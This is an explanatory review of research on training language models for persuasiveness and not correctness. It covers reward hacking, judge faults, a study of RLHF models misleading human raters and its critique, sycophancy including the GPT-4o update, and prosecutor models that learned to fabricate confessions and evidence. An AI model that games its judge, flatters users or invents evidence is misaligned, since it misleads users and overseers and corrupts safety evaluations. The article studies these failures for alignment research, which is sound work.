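# Training AI Models to Be Persuasive or to Be Correct: Effects on Science and Alignment Research

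## What it means to reward persuasion instead of correctness

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It first learns from a very large body of existing writing. Developers then train it further on its own answers. Each answer receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The score comes from a judge, which is a human rater, a second model that imitates human raters, or a language model with written grading instructions. Judges can mistakenly accept a wrong answer, so an answer's *persuasiveness* differs from its *correctness*. Persuasiveness is how likely the judge is to accept the answer, right or wrong. Correctness is whether the answer is right by a standard that does not depend on the judge's impression. Training rewards persuasiveness, but developers mostly want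 correctness, and they get it to the extent that the more persuasive answers are also the correct ones.

Researchers call the score used in training a *proxy reward* because it stands in for the quality they want. To test this proxy, they need a *reference judgement*, a stronger assessment not used in training, such as an answer key or the verdict of an expert who has a day instead of five minutes. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward without achieving what it is meant to measure. This problem is worst on a *hard-to-check task*, where even expert judgement is slow, disputed or systematically mistaken.

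### How a verdict becomes training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method behind ChatGPT's original success. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect human preferences between pairs of answers and use them to train a *reward model* to predict which answer people would rate higher. Third, the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards the answers that scored well.

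The reward model gives each answer a single score, r. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, and the formula has no term for whether an answer is true. As Lambert points out, the preferred answer in such data is often not correct. It only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

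A *rubric* splits the judge's verdict into a list of weighted criteria written for one question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each question and had another model check answers against them. In the simplest scheme, the reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all criteria. For example, if a rubric has two essential criteria (weight 1.0 each), an important one (0.7) and an optional one (0.3), an answer that misses one essential criterion and meets the rest earns 2.0 / 3.0, or 0.67. In a variant that did better in their tests, the judge reads the whole list and gives one overall grade.

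For some questions, a program can judge the response. Training a model on these judgments is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If the question asks for the sum of all primes below 20, the program extracts the final answer from the response and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. If the task is to write code, the program runs the code against a set of tests. Gunjal and colleagues treat this kind of reward as a rubric with a single criterion.

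All these rewards can drive the same kind of update. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model writes several answers to the same question. The procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two answers out of four pass, they receive +1 each and the failures receive −1 each, and the model becomes more likely to write the passing answers and less likely to write the failing ones. Because the update applies to the whole answer, it strengthens whatever the passing answers have in common, which may be a valid step of reasoning or an assured tone.

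*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, notes that GRPO amplifies anything the checker accepts, including mistakes. Its figures show that programs also misjudge answers, though they are often stricter than other judges. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model in the same role rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, a share called the *false positive rate*. Tests for code can be lenient too. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an attacker making repeated attempts found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

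### What a score contains

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias of the judge + noise

Bias here means a consistent preference for features that do not make an answer better, such as length, flattery or self-praise. Noise is random variation that could change the grade if the same answer were graded again. In these terms, reward hacking happens when the average bias term rises during training while average true quality stays the same or falls.

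Training can raise quality or bias but not noise, because no way of writing earns more luck than another. A lucky grade may push the model in a wrong direction for one step, but the next grade is as likely to push it back. Quality and bias depend on features of the text that the model can produce again. Training uses only their sum, so a point gained through better reasoning has the same effect on the model as a point gained through a more confident tone. Which of them grows depends on which is easier to raise. That may well be quality on a question the model can nearly solve, but on a question far beyond its ability, bias may be the only part of the score it can raise.

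*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding faults to an otherwise exact judge. The models learned to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the judge made moderate random errors, they learned more slowly but reached about the same accuracy as with a faultless judge. In other runs, the judge accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, still reasoned mostly correctly, and stopped improving too early, at 64.3% accuracy according to Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation computer code and invent its output. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the faultless judge.

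Those trigger words are artificial, but something similar happens with faults that nobody planted. In another study in the survey, the judge tended to reward phrases that sound like the start of a line of reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

Noise in the rewards slows training and can wreck it, but it does not teach the model a particular kind of wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi describe one model that rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the researchers had reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. With clean rewards, it reached 75.9%. A different model collapsed when they reversed 30%. In other experiments with a fixed training budget, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

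When a task is hard to check, people tend to miss the same things, which biases their feedback. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. This suggests that human judges are the safer target for heavy optimisation, but the rule describes ordinary preference data, not tasks that are hard to check.

### A worked example

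Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers, 80% of subtly wrong ones and 10% of obviously wrong ones. These numbers are hypothetical.

On an easy task, 50% of the model's answers are correct, 45% are obviously wrong and 5% are subtly wrong. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 45 correct ones, 4.5 obvious errors and 4 subtle errors. Most people would call this a good judge, since 84% of the answers it accepts are correct.

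On a hard task, the same model gives 5% correct answers, 75% obviously wrong ones and 20% subtly wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, the judge accepts 4.5 correct answers, 7.5 obvious errors and 16 subtle errors. Only 16% of the accepted answers are correct, and 57% are subtly wrong. The judge is no worse at spotting errors than before, but it receives far more of the subtle errors that it usually misses.

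Next, suppose the developer trains the model to answer in the same proportions as the accepted set, then repeats the selection. Developers do use this method of training on the best-scoring answers, which is called rejection sampling. The answers on the hard task then change as follows.

| Model's answers on the hard task | Correct | Obviously wrong | Subtly wrong | Share the judge accepts | Share of wrong answers the judge accepts |
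|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 5% | 75% | 20% | 28% | 25% |
| After one round | 16% | 27% | 57% | 63% | 58% |
| After two rounds | 23% | 4% | 73% | 79% | 76% |

Training improved correctness from 5% to 23%, but it improved persuasiveness more, from 28% to 79%. The share of wrong answers that were subtle also rose, from about a fifth at the start to about 94% after two rounds. The errors that survive selection are those the judge misses, so the judge's false positive rate tripled even though the judge had not changed. A judge's error rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to its error rate afterwards. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar measurement made outside training, in which the share of wrong answers that one judge correctly rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger.

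If the rounds continue, obvious errors disappear almost at once, leaving correct answers and subtle errors. Each round multiplies the ratio of correct to subtly wrong answers by 90/80. The ratio starts at one to four, so correct answers outnumber subtle errors from the twelfth round on and eventually replace nearly all of them. In the long run, the kind of answer the judge accepts most often becomes the most common, however rare it was at the start.

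If the judge accepts 95% of subtle errors instead of 80%, it slightly prefers them to correct answers. Accuracy still rises at first, from 5% to 14.5% and then to 17.7%, because the judge is filtering out obvious errors. It begins to fall in the third round. After fifty rounds, fewer than 2% of the answers are correct, and the judge accepts about 95% of all answers. Lambert describes the same pattern in actual training runs as over-optimisation, in which the true objective improves for a while and then gets worse while the reward keeps rising.

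Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a version of this for GRPO and compare the process to natural selection among kinds of answer. If p is the share of wrong answers, their equation for its rate of change is

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

Here η sets the speed of learning, σ is the spread of the rewards, and J is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. The other factors are all positive, so wrong answers die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below zero. In experiments on Python programming tasks with random errors added to the reward, training did switch from learning to unlearning as J crossed zero.

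The equation uses the current value of J, which can change during training. With the judge that accepts 95% of subtle errors, J is 0.62 before training, 0.19 after one round and −0.02 after two, which is when accuracy starts to fall. A developer who measured J only before training would have had no warning. Egashira and colleagues also found that, in practice, training can collapse completely even when the initial false positive rate is very low.

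It is less clear how often real judges cross that line. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) looked at sets of software tests with natural gaps. It argues that such tests, though too accepting, still separate right from wrong on average, so J stays well above zero and wrong answers should not multiply. Gupta and Joshi report that in a study of such tests, the amount of falsely rewarded code did not grow over 800 training steps. The averages hide large differences between tasks, since repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of the false acceptances. Still, a lenient judge is not enough by itself to ruin a model. The danger arises when the model can learn to produce a kind of wrong answer that the judge accepts more readily than correct ones.

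Training can also lead to the bad outcome when the judge has no preference for errors, because selection can only make answers the model already produces more common. Rad and colleagues note that if a model never produces a correct answer to some question, this kind of training cannot supply one. In the example, suppose the share of correct answers starts at zero and the original judge, which prefers correct answers, is used. The model still ends up producing only subtle errors because those are the best answers the judge sees.

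### Lying, inability and persuasive error

A model can learn to write persuasive errors without lying, which would require it to assert something it believes is false. The worked example involves only kinds of answer and their rates of acceptance, and errors that earn reward can be reinforced whether or not the model represents them as errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, call this effect "U-Sophistry", with the U standing for "unintended", because no developer in their experiments set out to produce it. Deception may also occur. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studied models trained to change a reader's beliefs and traced their fabrications to both deception and hallucination, the production of false statements without an intent to deceive. A method that detects when a model contradicts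 its own beliefs will not catch errors that the model has no belief about.

Persuasive error also differs from lack of ability. Before selection, the model in the example is bad at the hard task, but three quarters of its answers are obviously wrong, and a reader can reject most of them. After two rounds, the model is right more often, but a reader will accept one of its wrong answers three times out of four. Greater ability would reduce the number of wrong answers, whereas selection by a fallible judge changes which wrong answers remain, and it can do so whether ability rises, falls or stays the same.

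### Results that nobody can check in time

Science can reward persuasion over correctness because research is usually judged well before anyone knows whether it is right. A reviewer can check a calculation, but whether an experiment supports its conclusion is a matter of judgement that may take years of further work to settle. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. Physics recovered because later experiments could overturn accepted ideas. That correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

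The problem is harder in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims that people intend for them. Researchers can check whether a new model is more capable by running it on a benchmark, but they cannot safely check whether a very capable model would cause serious harm by giving it the chance to do so. They have to rely on indirect evidence and judge how strong it is. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI systems doing this research could therefore produce convincing but badly mistaken evidence of safety, even if none of them had any hidden aim. In most sciences the next good experiment would expose a persuasive mistake, but in alignment research the mistake may not be exposed until the system is deployed.

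## Human raters with a few minutes per answer

To measure how convincing a model's mistakes are, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the raters do not. Wen and colleagues trained models with RLHF on two sets of such questions and paid people to judge answers from before and after the training. The raters had 3 minutes for some answers and 10 for others, and the human study took 150 hours.

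### Stories and programs

QuALITY is a reading test with passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Several people with no time limit had determined the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept that answer and the most popular wrong one, and had the model pick one and argue for it. APPS is a set of programming problems averaging 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test. The models were small, with 7 billion parameters.

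For the story questions, the experimenters tried two reward models. A task-specific one imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such questions. A general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers.

The experimenters had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how people check code. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward was therefore 1 for a program that passed the two easiest tests and 0 for any other. This reward predicted the raters' verdicts better than actual correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49. The correlation between one rater's verdicts and another's was 0.63.

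The 35 raters for the story questions were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could read the passage and had 3 minutes to judge each answer. The 10 raters for the programs were students with Python experience. They had 10 minutes per answer and could write tests and run the code. Raters earned more for correct judgments and did not know which model had written an answer. The experimenters had already used a trial round to screen out applicants who were careless or simply agreed with the model.

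| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, and Wen and colleagues recorded a fall of 1.8 points with the general reward model. With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong more than half the time.

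The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise cannot come from a change in which questions it failed. With about 100 questions per setting, the figures could be off by several percentage points, but chance is unlikely to explain rises of 18 to 24 points. The raters also did not put in less effort after the model's training. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after, and on the programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

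In another run, the experimenters rewarded the model for actual correctness instead. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate went up much less than before. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the effect, though the comparison is imperfect for the stories because nothing in that run rewarded the quality of the arguments, which stayed unconvincing and left many raters unsure.

### How the wrong answers persuaded people

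Models made up evidence for the story questions both before and after training. The invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or supported the other answer before training, but it looked more like real evidence afterward. In one case, the model used invented statistics to argue about the economics of open-access publishing, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. The trained model also selectively quoted real lines from the story. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other, which made the error easy to notice. Such contradictions became rarer after training, and the remaining fallacies were harder to spot.

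The wrong programs changed in a similar way. Before training, they typically failed the first test a rater wrote. After training, some passed all three to five of the rater's tests, which the model had never seen. The programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up reading the code and relied on their tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, yet the rater caught the error only in the untrained model's program.

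Raters could limit the damage if they knew when they couldn't judge an answer reliably. In the story task, however, they marked more wrong answers as right with 100% confidence after the model was trained. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people and language models judge fallacies, found that people were about equally confident whether or not an argument contained a fallacy, and that language models were more confident than people.

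Asking raters to review their choices may not help much either. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found that human annotators and AI judges often failed to notice when an experimenter had reversed their stated preference. The usual measures of reward model quality did not reveal the corrupted labels.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors with a probe, a small classifier whose input is the numbers a network computes while it works. They measured the difference between a model's internal state on a true statement and on a false one, then checked for the same difference while the model was answering. Earlier researchers had tried this on a "sleeper agent", a model that its developers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe scored 99.3% at telling the flawed programs from the good ones, where guessing scores 50%. On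 the model trained with RLHF, the method did little better than guessing, even after Wen and colleagues tried to improve it.

One plausible reason is that a sleeper agent switches between two ways of behaving, which produces a difference the probe can detect. A model that has learned to argue well for whatever answer it picks may do much the same thing whether that answer is right or wrong.

### The re-examination

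Much of the study's appeal was that Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice, whereas earlier experiments had built misleading models on purpose. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They had planned to build on the study, but when they reran its code for the story questions, their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time. The letter was A in some runs and B in others. The model that Wen and colleagues had released chose B for 88.5% of questions even before RLHF.

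The code turned out to cut every story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether the remaining text was enough to settle the question, and its answer was no in roughly 87% of cases. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, and none of the story.

A model without access to the relevant part of the story can do little better than guess, and this model's accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after. A reward model without the story cannot distinguish real quotations from invented ones. With both faults, training could only improve how good the argument sounded.

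Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2, which could not handle texts that long, to Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased.

To see which change mattered, they kept the new model and instructions but cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the gain depended on access to the story. But they defined reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and this no longer happened. The original decline therefore depended on the model or on details of the instructions, and they did not find out which. Their definition is also strict. Accuracy had originally fallen by only 1.8 points, and the more important finding was that approval rose without any gain in correctness.

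The programming task had milder faults. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues wrote in the December 2025 version of their critique that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs.

The researchers did not retrain the programming model, repeat the human study, or redo the runs with the task-specific reward model, though that reward model had also learned to judge answers without seeing the stories. Each repaired run took about three days on eight high-end processors, and their academic budget was tight.

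### What survives

In the December 2025 version, the original authors also replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, meant to imitate supervisors who cannot check everything. They wrote that real raters with limited time cannot read a long article to verify each answer, and that many companies without the computing power of the largest laboratories also cut their training texts short. They considered the deception unintended because they had neither prompted the model to deceive anyone nor directly rewarded it for doing so.

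The point about raters is fair, since a passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,700 words, far more than most people can read in three minutes. But a rater with the passage can look up a quotation, which the reward model could not. The defence of shortening the passage for the model itself is weaker. People worry about RLHF on hard tasks because a model may know more than its judge and use that knowledge to persuade it. In this experiment, the model knew little more than the judge, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model that could find the right answer would choose to argue for a wrong one. A developer who noticed that the model could not see the relevant text would normally fix the problem, and the published paper did not mention it.

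The human results are harder to dismiss. The raters had the stories and were trying to be right, yet they accepted 65% to 70% of the trained model's wrong answers, compared with 41% to 47% before training. Persuasion learned against an automatic judge thus also worked on people who had no part in the training. Although the faults in the code don't change how the raters responded to the answers they saw, they matter for estimating how likely such training is in practice. Chandna and colleagues think the reported effects are much too large for ordinary RLHF.

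The repaired run reached 72% accuracy, so 28% of its answers were wrong, and no rater saw those. Training can make a model more accurate while making its remaining errors more convincing, as in the worked example with the lenient judge. Finding out whether that happened here would require repeating the human study with the repaired models.

### Agreement as a form of persuasion

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products. The best-documented form is *sycophancy*, telling users what they already believe or want to hear.

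Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, first showed that five commercial assistants were sycophantic. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. They then looked for the cause in the training data, using 15,000 pairs of answers that human raters had compared. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful, polite or in line with the user's views, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature mattered to the raters. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors of preference, though no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

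A small preference can matter more when the false answer is well written. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

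Crowd workers without internet access also tended to prefer the truthful explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeing answers were not flattering them, though some workers may have shared the misconceptions. Each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so the workers were judging very persuasive answers, and ordinary ones should fool them less often.

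During reinforcement learning against this reward model, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to slant its feedback towards what they liked. In a separate test, some kinds of sycophancy decreased when the reward model was used to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain when it goes which way. In an idealised version of RLHF, training changes the probability of each answer according to

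new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections. With β = 1 the share of agreeing answers rises to 40%, and with β = 2 to 65%. If agreeing answers score one point lower instead, the share falls to 8% with β = 1. The direction depends on which kind of answer the reward favours for that prompt.

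To measure how often reward models favor agreement with a false belief, researchers had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it for each of many prompts, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Selecting the highest-scoring answers then increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts. Developers could subtract a penalty from the reward for agreeing with false beliefs, but they would need a detector of such agreement that stays accurate when the model is trained against it.

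Shapira and colleagues also suggest that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because people who hold a misconception will tend to reward answers that share it. They did not test this, but users who give feedback in a chat product are rating answers to their own prompts.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.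 Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

This was an ordinary commercial training run, so the objection about unrealistic code does not apply. But it is weaker evidence about cause than an experiment, because OpenAI made several changes at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also published no figures on whether the answers had become less accurate.

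The release decision shows how a persuasive model can pass its tests. OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, though some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. Like the new reward, the trial largely measured whether users liked the answers, so it was poorly suited to detecting that the model had learned to please them at the expense of other things.

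OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trials look good. This can catch flattery, which testers may notice from the tone of a few conversations. It protects less against errors like those in the story task, where raters had the passage and used their full three minutes but still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers.

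## Training a model to win over a juror

Persuasion is an unwanted side effect of RLHF, but it is the goal in sales, campaigning and negotiation, where a developer can reward a model directly for changing someone's mind. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* reports what models learned from such a reward when they played the prosecutor in historical criminal trials.

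### The trials

The cases come from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose published proceedings run from 1674 to 1913. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had split the transcripts into separate items of evidence, such as a constable's statement about where he found some stolen clothes. Invented facts are easier to identify here than in most arguments because each case has a fixed list of evidence, and any specific fact that appears neither on that list nor in the charge is made up.

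The experimenters used 1,121 of the 1,221 cases for training and kept 100 for testing. The prosecutors were two small models from the Qwen3 family, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a larger Qwen model played the juror. The prosecutor saw all the evidence, while the juror saw only a summary of the case. In each of three rounds, the prosecutor wrote an argument of about 500 words, and the juror replied with its reasons and a probability that the defendant was guilty. A "neutral" juror started at 50%, and a "stubborn" one started at 10% with instructions to demand overwhelming proof.

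The reward was the juror's final probability minus the starting probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format. Moving the juror from 10% to 80% therefore earned 0.70 before the bonus, regardless of whether the evidence was real or the defendant was guilty. Training ran for 100 steps of GRPO.

The experimenters told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented, and told the juror that the prosecutor might hold evidence back but that whatever it revealed was true. The juror therefore had no reason to doubt an invented fact and no way to check it. There was also no defence lawyer to object, as an opponent could in a debate. Real juries are better protected, but many readers of sales pitches and research reports are in a similar position because they never see the underlying records.

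To track how the prosecutors argued, the experimenters used another copy of the juror's model as an auditor to check each game for 42 persuasive tactics. They classed 11 of these as misaligned. Some distort the facts, by inventing evidence or misrepresenting real evidence. Others coerce the juror, for example by dictating the probability it should report or misstating the burden of proof. Computer science PhD students reviewed the auditor's judgments on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them. Reviewing existing judgments tends to raise agreement, and none of the 30 games came from a model trained on the juror's belief alone.

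### What the prosecutors learned

Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model raised the stubborn juror's belief in guilt by 49 percentage points on average, from 10% to 59%. After training, it raised that belief by 86 points, to 96%. Training increased the 8-billion-parameter model's effect from 37 points to 86. A juror who starts at 10% can move by at most 90 points, so both trained models came close to the limit.

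Against this juror, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six, and the number of different misaligned tactics per game rose by more than 25%. The smaller model invented evidence in nearly all games after training against the stubborn juror, compared with 73% after training against the neutral one. A likely reason is that the real evidence in a case may be enough to convince a neutral juror, but a stubborn one can demand more proof than the record contains.

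The prosecutor also learned from the juror's replies what evidence was missing. In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor began with mostly real evidence, including the constable's discovery of the clothes under a bed in a locked room. The juror raised its estimate of the probability of guilt to 45% but pointed out that there was no eyewitness and no confession. In the next round, the prosecutor made up a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from the pub, although the trial took place no later than 1913, before surveillance video existed. It also claimed that the probability of guilt was now over 90%.

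After the courtroom training, both models also made things up substantially more in two settings they had not trained in, and the larger model's number of fabrications more than doubled. In one setting, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house with known features, such as a garage or a quiet location. In the other, a nutritionist gives a patient advice based on facts known to be true or false. The nutrition test is narrow, with only 28 games built from the same five facts, but the house test has 211 games.

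### Why invention paid

Training might have increased invention because only dishonest tactics moved the juror. To check, the experimenters analysed 8,800 games against the stubborn juror, played under varied instructions, some of which ordered the model to use a single tactic. They wanted to know whether games containing a given tactic ended with a more convinced juror. A simple comparison would mislead, because some cases have stronger evidence and some instructions produce better arguments. They therefore adjusted each result:

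adjusted belief = final belief − effect of the set-up − effect of the case

For example, if a case usually ends at 80%, a final belief of 85% counts as 5 points above expectation. The researchers adjusted the record of which tactics each game contained in the same way, then measured the correlation between the adjusted beliefs and the adjusted tactics.

Misrepresenting evidence, telling the juror what to believe and inventing evidence were among the tactics most strongly associated with success. Some legitimate tactics, including logical argument, also did well, but the reward did not favor them over dishonest ones. Inventing evidence is probably also easier to learn, because a fake confession suits almost any case, while a good logical argument depends on the evidence in the case. The correlations do not prove that each tactic swayed the juror, because one game can contain several tactics.

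### Whether the model recognised its inventions

A prosecutor that invents a confession may know that it is lying, or it may have lost track of what is in the evidence. The experimenters collected claims that the models had invented before training, halfway through it and at the end, and asked the models from each stage whether the claims were true. Sometimes they gave the model the case and the evidence and asked directly. Other times they replayed the trial to just before the invention, had the judge interrupt with the same question, and required a truthful answer.

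Fabrications from late in training were easier to recognise as false, which fits with them becoming bolder as training went on. But the trained models were worse than the untrained ones at recognising the same fabrications, and all the models did worse when questioned mid-trial. The experimenters therefore attribute some of the fabrication to hallucination.

The answers given mid-trial are weak evidence for this, because a model knowingly keeping up a lie would also insist the claim was true. The answers to the direct questions are more informative, since the model had left the prosecutor's role and had less reason to defend the claim. Training made those answers worse too.

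### Four remedies

As the mildest remedy, the experimenters gave the prosecutor definitions of all 42 tactics and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. Before any training on the juror's belief, this guidance reduced the number of forbidden tactics per game by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger.

The researchers then added a first step, training the prosecutor to imitate 614 clean games, in which the auditor had found no forbidden tactic. When the games came from GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, forbidden tactics fell by 45% in the smaller model and 16% in the larger. When each model learned from its own clean games, forbidden tactics fell by 19% and 27%, respectively.

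These gains faded once the models trained on the juror's belief, although the models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat more honest. In one assault case, the prosecutor listed the rules in its reasoning and noted that it would make no false claims. It then showed the juror an invented letter and said that someone had checked it against the original estate records.

The third remedy changed the reward itself, much as a rubric can subtract points for a named fault:

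reward = change in belief + format bonus − 0.3 × number of forbidden tactics used

Each forbidden tactic now canceled the reward for raising the juror's belief by 30 percentage points. Ignoring the format bonus, a prosecutor that moved the juror from 10% to 96% with two kinds of forbidden tactic would earn 0.86 − 0.60 = 0.26, while one that reached only 50% by honest means would earn 0.40. However, the formula counts each kind of tactic only once per game, so six inventions would reduce the reward no more than one would.

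| Training | Forbidden tactics per game (smaller, larger model) | Change in the juror's belief (smaller, larger model) |
|---|---|---|
| Juror's belief only | up more than 25% in both | +76%, +132% |
| Guidance and penalties | −57%, −55% | +27%, +26% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations and penalties | −72%, −61% | +31%, +49% |

Combining all three worked best. It gave the small models a balance of persuasiveness and honesty comparable to that of two much stronger models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. However, persuasiveness grew less than half as much as it did in training on belief alone. This comparison is rough because the models did not start from the same point.

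In the same theft case, a penalised model could still sway the juror without a forged confession or video. The smaller model, trained with the full combination, argued from the hidden clothes, the locked room and the defendants' denials. The juror moved to 35% after the first round and 82% after the second.

The penalties reduced coercion more than distortion, so most of the remaining tactics misled the juror about the facts. The same auditor set the penalties and measured the results, so some of the improvement could come from models learning to evade it. The students' review is somewhat reassuring because it included games by penalised models, but those models were only halfway through training.

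For the fourth remedy, which followed from the recognition test, the experimenters taught the model to tell real evidence from invented evidence while also training it on the juror's belief. Some of the false examples were real items with one detail changed, so that the model could not rely on length or style. It became almost perfect at spotting inventions but used about as many forbidden tactics as before. The penalties, by contrast, reduced its use of forbidden tactics without making it much better at recognising inventions. When the reward favours invention, being able to recognise a false claim is evidently not enough to stop a model from making it.

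### From model jurors to people

A model juror may be persuaded by things that would not persuade a person. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and say publicly when a reply has changed their mind. Eight models had to predict which replies had succeeded. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the people ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. The models agreed with one another much more. The Old Bailey experimenters' main check on their juror was to replace it with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The remedies compared similarly with the new juror, but because models tend to agree with one another, this is weak evidence of how people would respond.

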